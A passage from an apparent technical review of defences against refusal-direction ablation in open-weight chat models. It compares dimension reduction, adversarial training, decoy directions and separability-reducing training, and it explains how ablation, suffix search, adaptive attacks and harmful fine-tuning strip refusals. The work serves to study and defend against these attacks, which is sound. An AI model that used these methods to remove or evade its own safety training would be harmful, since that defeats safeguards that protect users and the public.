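Protection rises as the number of dimensions falls, as the theory predicts. But perplexity also rises, which suggests less coherent text, and it reached 12.6 in one of the models with eight projected heads. Gibberish counts as safe, so a broken model would also get a high safety score. Teo and colleagues think that with too many projected heads the model defaults to refusing everything.

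Their evidence for that last point is weak, because they measured refusals of harmless prompts only while steering the models towards refusal. Measuring how often the models refuse these prompts without steering would settle it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of lower dimension from that of general damage, because projecting more heads both lowers the dimension and disturbs more heads.

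### Three missing tests

Teo and colleagues did not report a sweep over the number of dimensions, a control with a full-width layer, or an attack adapted to the defence.

A sweep would keep the projection in one head and vary its number of dimensions, for example from 16 to 128. If dimension is the cause, protection should grow as the number falls and disappear as it approaches 128. If protection stayed the same throughout, some other property of the projection would have to be the cause.

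A full-width control would insert the same kind of component without narrowing anything. For random projection, this could be a random 128-by-128 matrix, which almost always has full rank and so loses no information, but still disturbs attention. In the earlier example of a query and key, a random Gaussian map to 128 dimensions would typically change the dot product by about 10, compared with 14 for a map to 64. For the bottleneck, the control would be an inserted layer 4,096 wide, with the same activation function and training. The existing controls have no inserted component, so they measure the effect of fine-tuning but not its effect on a model that has to compensate for a disturbance. If the full-width versions resisted steering about as well as the narrow ones, lower dimension would not explain the resistance.

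Adaptive attacks would measure security more directly than these tests, which used two steering attacks that Arditi and colleagues had designed for undefended models, plus the suffix search. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for other directions, remove several together, or alter the defence itself. Someone with the weights can try all of this without a time limit, and no result so far shows how much extra work the defences would cause.

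Adaptation is a particular concern with random projection, because it leaves the residual stream, where the attack acts, at full width.

### Earlier defences for image classifiers

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) tried a similar idea on image classifiers in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They projected images onto their leading principal components and trained classifiers on the result, hoping to stop attackers from using the discarded dimensions. In their tests, attackers had to change an image up to five times as much to fool the classifier, and accuracy on normal images usually fell by only 0.5 to 2%. They tested attackers who knew about the defence and acknowledged that it did not stop every attack.

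Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt this defence for handwritten digits. They trained 26 classifiers that kept between 9 and all 784 dimensions, and attacked each one with full knowledge of it. Images had to be changed nearly three times as much to fool the classifier with 25 dimensions as the one with 784. Comparing only those two would have made the defence look successful.

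But all 26 were fully connected networks, a simple design that is easy to fool. Almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, was more robust and more accurate than the best of them, even with no defence. To hold the design fixed, Carlini and Wagner then projected each image onto its leading components, mapped it back to full size, and trained a convolutional network on the projected images. This network was no more robust than an undefended convolutional network. This kind of control is missing for language models.

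They also examined a defence that applied principal components to a network's hidden layers to detect manipulated images. Its designers had reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks without false alarms, but that result depended on a weak attack. Against a stronger attack on handwritten digits, which was not designed to evade detection, the first stage caught 62% and wrongly flagged 37% of normal images.

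*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) combines dimension reduction with noise removal, and concedes that each defence fails on its own when the attacker adapts to it. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that dimension reduction suits the narrower task of deciding whether an input belongs to one familiar class, because a full classifier needs the detail that compression removes. A chat model needs even more detail than an image classifier.

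The analogy with image classifiers is limited because an attacker on a classifier has to keep the change small, while someone who steers a language model can change its hidden states as much as they like. Both kinds of defence still need to be compared with a fair baseline and tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

### Training a network to use fewer dimensions

A different approach trains the network itself to keep its representations in few dimensions. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, added a penalty to the training of image classifiers. During training, a side branch tries to reproduce the hidden states with a matrix W of limited rank, and the penalty includes

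‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²

where a is a hidden state and b is a learned offset. The penalty is small only if the hidden states lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The branch is absent when the finished network runs, so the network keeps its full width. Projecting the hidden states of an ordinary network after training did not make it more robust, which suggests that the benefit comes from learning different features.

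The results for ResNet-50, a large image classifier, look very strong on a ten-class dataset. The table gives its accuracy under white-box attacks and under black-box attacks, which do not use the network's weights.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary network, white-box | Low-rank network, white-box | Low-rank network, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
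| 10 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The white-box figures for the low-rank network are almost certainly too high. An attacker with the weights can also use any black-box attack, so white-box accuracy should never exceed black-box accuracy. Here it is 22 to 56 points higher, and it barely falls when the attacker can change each pixel two and a half times as much. This is probably because the white-box attack follows the network's gradients and the penalty made them uninformative. The true accuracy at the smallest change is at most 56.8%, which may still be better than the ordinary network's 31.0%.

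The modest gain in the smaller ResNet-18 is more credible, because black-box attacks on it were weaker than white-box attacks, as they should be. At the smallest change, the penalty raised white-box accuracy from 26.7% to 31.3% when applied at one layer and to 37.6% when applied at two.

The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, but even without the penalty its hidden states had an effective rank of only about 10, so the layer's width did not show how many dimensions its representations used. Sanyal and colleagues also compared their method with pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Pruning ResNet-50 made it easier to attack, cutting accuracy at the smallest change from 31.0% to 14.5%. Making a network smaller can therefore have the opposite effect on robustness from making its representations lower-dimensional.

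### Refusal in compressed language models

Developers often compress language models to save memory, and these compressed models can be used to check whether compression disturbs refusal. The three common methods are pruning, which sets some weights to zero; quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits; and low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Only factorisation is designed to lower the rank of a model's matrices, and none of the three methods in its usual form narrows the residual stream.

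Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by half, using two pruning and two quantisation methods. They found a single refusal direction in every compressed model they analysed. In the compressed versions of Llama 2, removing that direction stopped most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They report similar results for Llama 3. A model can therefore still be steered after losing half its weights.

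Quantisation hardly moved the direction, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the new and original directions. Pruning seemed to move it a long way, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.90, but these figures partly reflect the search picking a different layer or token position in most pruned models. In the one pruned model where it picked the same layer and position, the cosine was 0.90.

Chhabra and Khalili argue that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones. Their numbers give only mixed support. They pruned each model twice with a method that decides which weights matter by running sample text, once with refused harmful requests and once with ordinary instructions:

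| Model | Sample text for pruning | Cosine with original direction | Attack success, adversarial suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | None (original model) | 1 | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refused harmful requests | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | None (original model) | 1 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refused harmful requests | 0.73 | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 13% |

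In both models, the version whose direction moved further was safer. Safety seems to depend more on whether the pruning spared the weights involved in refusal than on how far the direction moved.

Their remedy goes against the idea of removing the refusal direction. They strengthened the pruned models' tendency to write along the original direction r at one layer, by replacing a weight matrix W with

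W + α r rᵀ W

for a small positive α. The rate at which the models answered plain harmful requests fell by 17% to 41% of its previous value, with little effect on ordinary tasks. A stronger direction helps against prompts, but an attacker with the weights could presumably still ablate it.

Other work on pruning confirms that which weights are removed matters more than how many. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wei and colleagues in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. The 2025 paper describes a method that spares the parts of the model involved in refusal, and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than with ordinary pruning for the same amount of computing. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also removes about 3% of parameters, but searches for those that contribute to unsafe replies, which lowered the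 rate of such replies to about 4% in two Mistral models. In another test, removing 3% uniformly in a single pass cut a model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70.

Targeted pruning can protect a model even after its refusals have been removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes removing weights that contribute to harmful answers. In Llama and in the versions of OLMo with the fullest safety training, harmful output stayed low even after refusal was ablated. In a Mistral model without explicit safety training, and in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning alone, pruning no longer helped once refusal was ablated. Of the methods in the compression literature, this one comes closest to a defence against direction ablation, but it works by removing an ability to do harm rather than by reducing the dimension of the model's representations.

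Quantisation affects refusal less predictably than the stable direction suggests. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can weaken or strengthen refusal. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 1.5B refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits per weight but wrote one at 4 bits, though a single prompt is little evidence of how often this happens. Quantisation also doesn't change the number of dimensions, so a change in refusal after quantisation is not by itself evidence about the effect of dimension.

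Low-rank factorisation is the closest of the three to Teo and colleagues' proposal. For an n-by-m matrix, it keeps the r largest singular values and stores r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. A rank of 1,024 halves the storage for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) applied three versions of this method to Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B. The compressed models were generally more robust to altered inputs, but worse at judging whether an action was wrong without examples to follow, and less fair between groups.

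Part of the gain in robustness comes from how it is measured. Asante and colleagues measure how much accuracy drops between clean and altered inputs, so a model that has become worse on clean inputs has less accuracy to lose. Their altered inputs are reworded sentences in classification tasks, which have little to do with refusal, and the version of Llama 2 they compressed is a base model without safety training. The most direct test of Teo and colleagues' claim would be to factorise a chat model to several ranks, without any training on refusals, and ablate the refusal direction at each rank.

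## Comparisons: compressing, spreading or hiding the safety signal

Other defences against direction ablation do not reduce the dimension of the model's representations. Some train the model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is removed, some spread the refusal over a longer reply, and some change what an attacker measures when looking for the direction. No study of these defences tested Teo and colleagues' designs, so any comparison with those designs is indirect. The studies show that a model can resist ablation with its representations at full dimension, and even when harmful and harmless prompts remain linearly separable.

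### Training refusal to survive ablation

One approach is to carry out the attack during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. On some of these examples they remove the refusal direction from the model's hidden states, so the model can reduce its training loss there only by learning to use other information to refuse. Their method, ReFAT, recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the direction moves as the weights change. It also trains on harmless requests, with nothing removed, so that the model keeps answering them normally.

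In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compute the direction once and remove it at random during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with a 50% chance at each training step, then removes each token's component along the direction in the selected layers with the same chance. It also trains the model on replies that open with harmful text and then turn into a refusal.

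Both studies include a control that had the same refusal training without ablation. These are the success rates of ablation attacks:

| Defence | Model | Original model | Refusal training only | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
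| DeepRefusal | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The two studies used different prompts, judges and versions of the attack, so their rows can't be compared with each other. Within each study, the controls show that most of the protection comes from training with the direction removed. The exception is ReFAT's Gemma 7B, where refusal training alone provided most of the protection.

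The Llama 2 result suggests that DeepRefusal partly moves the refusal direction instead of making it irrelevant. Attacks using the original model's direction never succeeded against the defended model, but attacks using a new direction computed from the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time. In Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal also resisted three other ways of constructing the direction, including two based on Wollschläger and colleagues' cones.

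Ablating more often during training increases both protection and over-refusal. In Llama 3 8B, with an ablation probability of 0.3 during training, ablation attacks still succeeded on 73.5% of harmful requests, compared with 3.3% at a probability of 0.5. Over-refusal, measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 20% with no ablation in training to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

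Results differ on whether recomputing the direction helps. Xie and colleagues recomputed it, following ReFAT, but ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. ReFAT worked in Yu and colleagues' own tests, so the result probably depends on details of the training.

Earlier evidence that prompt attacks work through the refusal direction came from one suffix in one small model. Yu and colleagues strengthened it by showing that four kinds of prompt attack moved hidden states roughly opposite to this direction in three models. Resetting the component along the direction to its usual value for harmful requests made nearly all the attacks fail. Consistent with this, ReFAT also helped against prompt attacks, cutting the success rate of the automated suffix search on Llama 3 8B from 27.1% to 13.3%. Teo and colleagues' designs did not reduce the success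 of the same kind of search on Llama 2 7B.

A third method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), trains the model to be bad at producing harmful answers after ablation. "Abliteration" commonly means ablating the refusal direction by editing the weights. At each step, ART ablates a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the copy assigns harmful answers a lower probability. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that ART reduced the success of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B by 34%. When they combined ART with another safeguard, ablation still succeeded 67% of the time.

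### Spreading refusal over the whole response

Standard refusals are short and alike, which may be why they are so easy to remove. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, therefore fine-tuned models on longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, for 10,000 examples in all. Like Labunets's remedy, their method, Extended-Refusal, varies the first words of a refusal, but it also delays the refusal itself.

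After ablation, the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 3B refused 90.9% and Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 96.7%. Ablation also lowered Llama 2's general-knowledge score from 46.4 to 41.8 and raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's perplexity from 26.7 to 49.5. Arditi and colleagues had found much smaller losses in ordinary chat models, so the attacker's direction in these models may encode more than refusal.

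This may be because replies to harmful and harmless requests no longer have to begin differently. Both could open with a neutral overview, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt may contain less information about whether a refusal is coming. If so, an attacker might do better by measuring hidden states later in the reply, where the explicit refusal begins. The study tested only standard ablation, so this remains an open question.

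### Disguising the direction

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning. The method, AMRA, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream. In the simplest case, it turns a matrix's output y into

y′ = y + (r̂ · y)(a − r̂)

where a is a random vector called an alias. The edit removes the component along r̂ and adds the same multiple of a. Later layers still expect the original signal, so AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream to bring their outputs back close to what they were.

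This edit is linear, so the alias is also a direction, and a difference in means could in principle find it. The disguise probably works better if each matrix has its own alias, because then no single vector covers the whole network.

Truong scores refusal on a scale that can go below zero, so the scores are not percentages of responses. Ablation lowered the original Llama 3 8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7, while the version with AMRA scored 7.8 after ablation. The original Gemma 2 9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0, and the version with AMRA scored −1.3 after ablation, so the attack still removed much of the refusal. AMRA also cut Gemma's accuracy in school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%, although Llama lost only 1.4 points.

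Truong notes that the defence is useless if an attacker can get the original weights. This applies to any defence that a developer adds after releasing a model.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a false signal by repurposing a few little-used MLP neurons. Each neuron measures the hidden state's component along r̂ and, if it is positive, writes a large decoy vector perpendicular to r̂. The decoy's size grows roughly with the square of the component, so harmful prompts receive much larger decoys than harmless ones. The difference in means then points mostly along the decoy, so an attacker who ablates that direction removes mostly the decoy.

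Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by 3 units along r̂, and the decoy adds a difference of 30 units along a perpendicular direction. The difference in means is then (3, 30), and its cosine with r̂ is about 0.1. Muhamed and colleagues prove an upper limit on this cosine. With one decoy, the limit is the refusal part of the difference divided by the amount by which the decoy's strength exceeds the strength of everything else. Here that is 3/(30 − 3) = 0.11.

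Ablating the difference in means always makes the two averages equal where the attacker measured it, so a small overlap does not by itself mean that the refusal signal survives. In this example, ablation removes the average difference of 3 units along r̂ as well as the decoy. The benefit must come from elsewhere in the network. If a later layer adds another 3 units along r̂ without a decoy, ablating the attacker's direction removes only about 1% of that new signal. This explanation is an inference from the mathematics, but it would fit Muhamed and colleagues' finding that the position of the decoys matters in models where refusal depends on a few layers.

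In Llama 3 8B, DDO lowered the average success rate of ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys lowered it only to 72.3%, so the choice of decoy directions matters. With DDO, the success rate was below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one GPU.

When the total strength of the decoy directions is limited, adding more of them makes each one weaker. If the limit is B, each of k perpendicular decoys can have a strength of at most B/√k, so a limit of 30 allows one decoy of strength 30 or four of strength 15. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, going from one group of decoys to four improved protection against the removal of many directions, but attacks that removed a single direction succeeded 27% of the time instead of 10%.

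### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Like Teo and colleagues, Brugere and colleagues try to make harmful and harmless prompts less separable, but they keep the model at full width. Their defence, INSEP, trains the model until the two kinds of prompt overlap along the difference in means. An attacker who computes that difference then finds a vector that has little to do with refusal.

INSEP measures separation with the ratio

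d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is the average component along r̂ for one kind of prompt and v is the variance of that component.

In the background section's toy model, the harmful prompts had components of 6, 3 and 3, and the harmless ones had 0, 1 and 2. The averages are 4 and 1, and the variances are 2 and 2/3, so d = 9/(8/3), or about 3.4. If training changed the harmful components to 0, 2 and 4, their average would be 2, their variance would be 8/3, and d would fall to 0.3. Doubling every hidden state would quadruple both the squared gap between the averages and the variances, so d would stay the same. For the same reason, shrinking every hidden state by the same factor would not reduce d.

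INSEP recomputes r̂ at every step, as an attacker would after each change to the model. It calculates d at every layer and, by default, trains against the layer where d is largest.

INSEP also looks for the prompts that are easiest to separate. At each step it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps 64 of each. It selects them along one fixed axis, because with fewer prompts than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly. To find the axis, it rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, then takes the direction along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average. It sorts the prompts along this axis and picks the two groups of 64 with the highest ratio. Brugere and colleagues argue that the best group is always a run of neighbouring prompts. This leaves 65 possible runs of each kind instead of about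 10³⁷ subsets, so there are only 4,225 pairs to check.

Lowering d alone could destroy the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The full training objective therefore has four terms:

L = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

- d₀ is the separation before training.
- R is the loss on the original model's own refusals of harmful requests.
- C is the loss on the original model's own answers to harmless requests.
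- P is the loss on refusals that follow an opening phrase of agreement.
- The λs are weights, with default values of 4, 4, 2 and 2.

For R and C, Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts the original model handled wrongly, such as harmful requests it answered. Training takes 150 steps and adjusts only small matrices added to the original model.

They also removed parts of the method and retrained Qwen2.5 7B. These are some of the results, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

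| Version | Harm under ablation | Coherent replies | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.80 | 99% | 5% |
| Full method | 0.05 | 100% | 7% |
| Random prompts and layers | 0.11 | 99% | 7% |
| Random prompts and layers, no separation term | 0.43 | 100% | 5% |
| No term for answers to harmless requests | 0.03 | 59% | 29% |

About half of the fall in harm, from 0.80 to 0.43, came from training on refusals and ordinary answers without trying to reduce separability. Teo and colleagues saw a similar effect in their fine-tuned Llama 2 controls. Reducing separability accounted for most of the rest, and choosing the most separable prompts and layers helped only a little.

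### Overlap without a loss of linear separability

Harmful and harmless prompts remain linearly separable after INSEP. In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the squared distance between the two averages from 5.06 to 0.05 and the AUROC along the difference in means from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. But the rescaled direction w = Σ⁻¹r still separated the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

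Both results are possible because a tiny difference can separate two groups if the hidden states hardly vary along it. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 0.2 along one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 0.1 along a second, where it is 0.02. The squared distance between the averages is 0.05. The groups are a quarter of a standard deviation apart along the difference in means, so they overlap almost completely there, but they are five standard deviations apart along the second coordinate.

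Ablating w did not help the attacker either. The defended model's harm score was 0.036, compared with 0.032 after ablating the difference in means. So in this model, harmful and harmless prompts were about as linearly separable as before, but removing either direction left refusal largely intact.

An attack's success seems to depend on whether the direction the attacker can estimate also controls refusal. A defence can break that connection without removing the linear information, whereas Teo and colleagues treat linear separability itself as the weakness. The geometric evidence comes from a single small model, mostly at one layer, but it agrees with Teo and colleagues' own result for Qwen2 7B, where random projection gave strong protection although probe accuracy dropped only slightly.

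### A benchmark of seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, ART, AMRA, Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and Booster. Circuit Breakers pushes hidden states on harmful text away from their original values, LAT trains a model to withstand computed disturbances to its hidden states, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edit weights to remove one or more directions, and the fifth supplies an agreeable opening for the model's reply.

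Their main measure is a composite score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. MMLU is the general-knowledge test. Taking the minimum of the three measures of behavior prevents a model from making up for gibberish with a low rate of over-refusal. For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075, over-refusal was the weakest of the three at 0.064, and general knowledge did not fall, so the composite is 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. (The table averages the scores of three training runs, which gives 0.86.)

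All columns but the last are for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Defence | Harm under ablation | Average harm, five attacks | Coherent replies | Harmless requests refused | Composite | Mean composite, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 100% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.35 | 98% | 6% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.38 | 99% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.35 | 87% | 8% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
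| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.80 | 0.52 | 99% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 54% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 99% | 4% | 0.29 | 0.39 |

AMRA's mean covers seven models, because its edit did not fit the design of Phi-4.

INSEP had the highest mean composite on every model. If the attacker uses whichever of the five attacks works best, INSEP's mean falls only to 0.74, compared with 0.40 for the next-best defence and 0.17 for undefended models. INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where ablation produced a harm score of 0.32. On Phi-4, it raised over-refusal from 10% to 22%.

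These rankings need some caution because the team that designed INSEP also designed the benchmark. INSEP trains specifically against agreeable openings, one of the five attacks, although leaving that attack out barely changes its lead. Default settings also lowered some rivals' scores. A search of 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B raised the best composite scores for Circuit Breakers, AMRA and ART to between 0.73 and 0.76, much closer to INSEP's 0.86 at its default settings.

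ReFAT's low scores are especially doubtful. Its average harm under ablation across the eight models was 0.64, worse than the 0.46 for no defence. But Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its paper and trained it on different data. Muhamed and colleagues tested a released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B, and ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests. However, that version refused about 40% of harmless requests that sounded risky, while Yu and colleagues had reported about 2%. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves, it worked well on three models, but ablation still succeeded more than half the time on Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. ReFAT seems sensitive to the model and the training setup.

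### Safe because broken

In six of the eight models, some other defence had lower harm than INSEP, but only by damaging the model:

- LAT brought average harm in Llama 3.2 1B down to 0.003, and the model refused 87% of harmless requests.
- AMRA reached 0.007 in Gemma 2 2B, and only 17% of the replies addressed the question.
- Circuit Breakers reached 0.011 in Mistral 7B, and 38% of the replies were incoherent.

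Ranking models by harm alone would put these broken ones first. MMLU does not reliably expose the problem, because a model can still pick the right multiple-choice option when it no longer writes usable answers. Mistral scored 0.609 on MMLU with Circuit Breakers, the same as with INSEP.

Phrase-based refusal scoring is inconsistent across these failures. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score on harmful requests. Teo and colleagues add a safety score, which can reveal gibberish because the two scores then differ, but cannot reveal indiscriminate refusal. If a model dodges every question, a phrase matcher also counts its answers as compliant, even though they contain nothing harmful.

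Brugere and colleagues measured the last problem on 500 harmful requests to the ART version of Llama 3.2 1B. A phrase matcher counted 8 refusals, while a language model judge counted 186. Most of the difference came from vague replies in which the model said it did not understand the request. But on INSEP's replies, a manual check of the 54 disagreements between the two methods found the judge wrong in 41, usually because it had counted a harmful answer as a refusal.

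The benchmark does not include DeepRefusal, Extended-Refusal, DDO or Teo and colleagues' designs. Llama 2 with random projection refused 28% of ordinary harmless prompts, and that over-refusal alone would cap its composite score at 0.72. The benchmark's harmless prompts are harder because they resemble harmful ones. The Llama 2 bottleneck model refused no ordinary harmless prompts, so it might score much higher.

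### Adaptive attackers and harmful fine-tuning

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP against attackers who estimate the refusal direction from the defended model, but not against attackers who use optimisation to search that model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended models. Most of the attackers' prompts came from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. When Brugere and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B with prompts from a separate collection, harm under ablation was still only 0.033, so the overlap probably does not explain the result for that model.

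Other defences have done poorly against attackers who adapt to them. When Muhamed and colleagues tested such attacks on defended versions of Llama 3 8B, the highest success rates against four defences, including ReFAT and DDO, ranged from 58% to 75%. INSEP was not among the four, so its low harm scores do not show that it would resist these attacks better.

A more basic limit is that the defences gave little or no protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned each defended version of Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps. The undefended model ended with a harm score of 0.73. The seven defended versions scored between 0.71 and 0.79, with INSEP at 0.72, and four were worse than the undefended model. The best attack without fine-tuning scored only 0.15 against INSEP, compared with 0.83 against the undefended model.

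This test covers a single small model, but Kuo and colleagues found the same for ART in Llama 3.1 8B, where it left the success of harmful fine-tuning unchanged. The five fine-tuning safeguards they tested did reduce that success, but they remained vulnerable to ablation.

These defences may therefore cost a determined attacker no more than a short fine-tuning run, though even that could deter casual users.

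### A defence that created a refusal direction

Training against one kind of attack can also create an opening for another. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tried to make models respond to a disguised harmful request as they would to the plain version. They worked with five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

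Activation consistency training runs the original model on the plain request and the model in training on the disguised one, then minimises

Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The method needs no example refusals. Using only about 100 pairs of requests per model and 100 harmless prompts, it reduced the success rate of a fixed set of disguised requests to 4% or less in four of the five models.

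Shah and colleagues then averaged the change in hidden states between the original and trained models at those tokens, which gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse almost all the disguised requests, and subtracting them from the trained model made it comply with most of those requests. Adding the directions at moderate strengths caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

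So the training protected the model against prompts largely by shifting its hidden states in a common direction, and anyone who could reverse the shift could undo much of the protection. This resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that one dominant direction controlled refusal after fine-tuning against jailbreaks. However, Shah and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector, and ablating the direction might have a different effect. Computing the vector their way also requires the model from before this training, and an attacker who had that model could use it instead.
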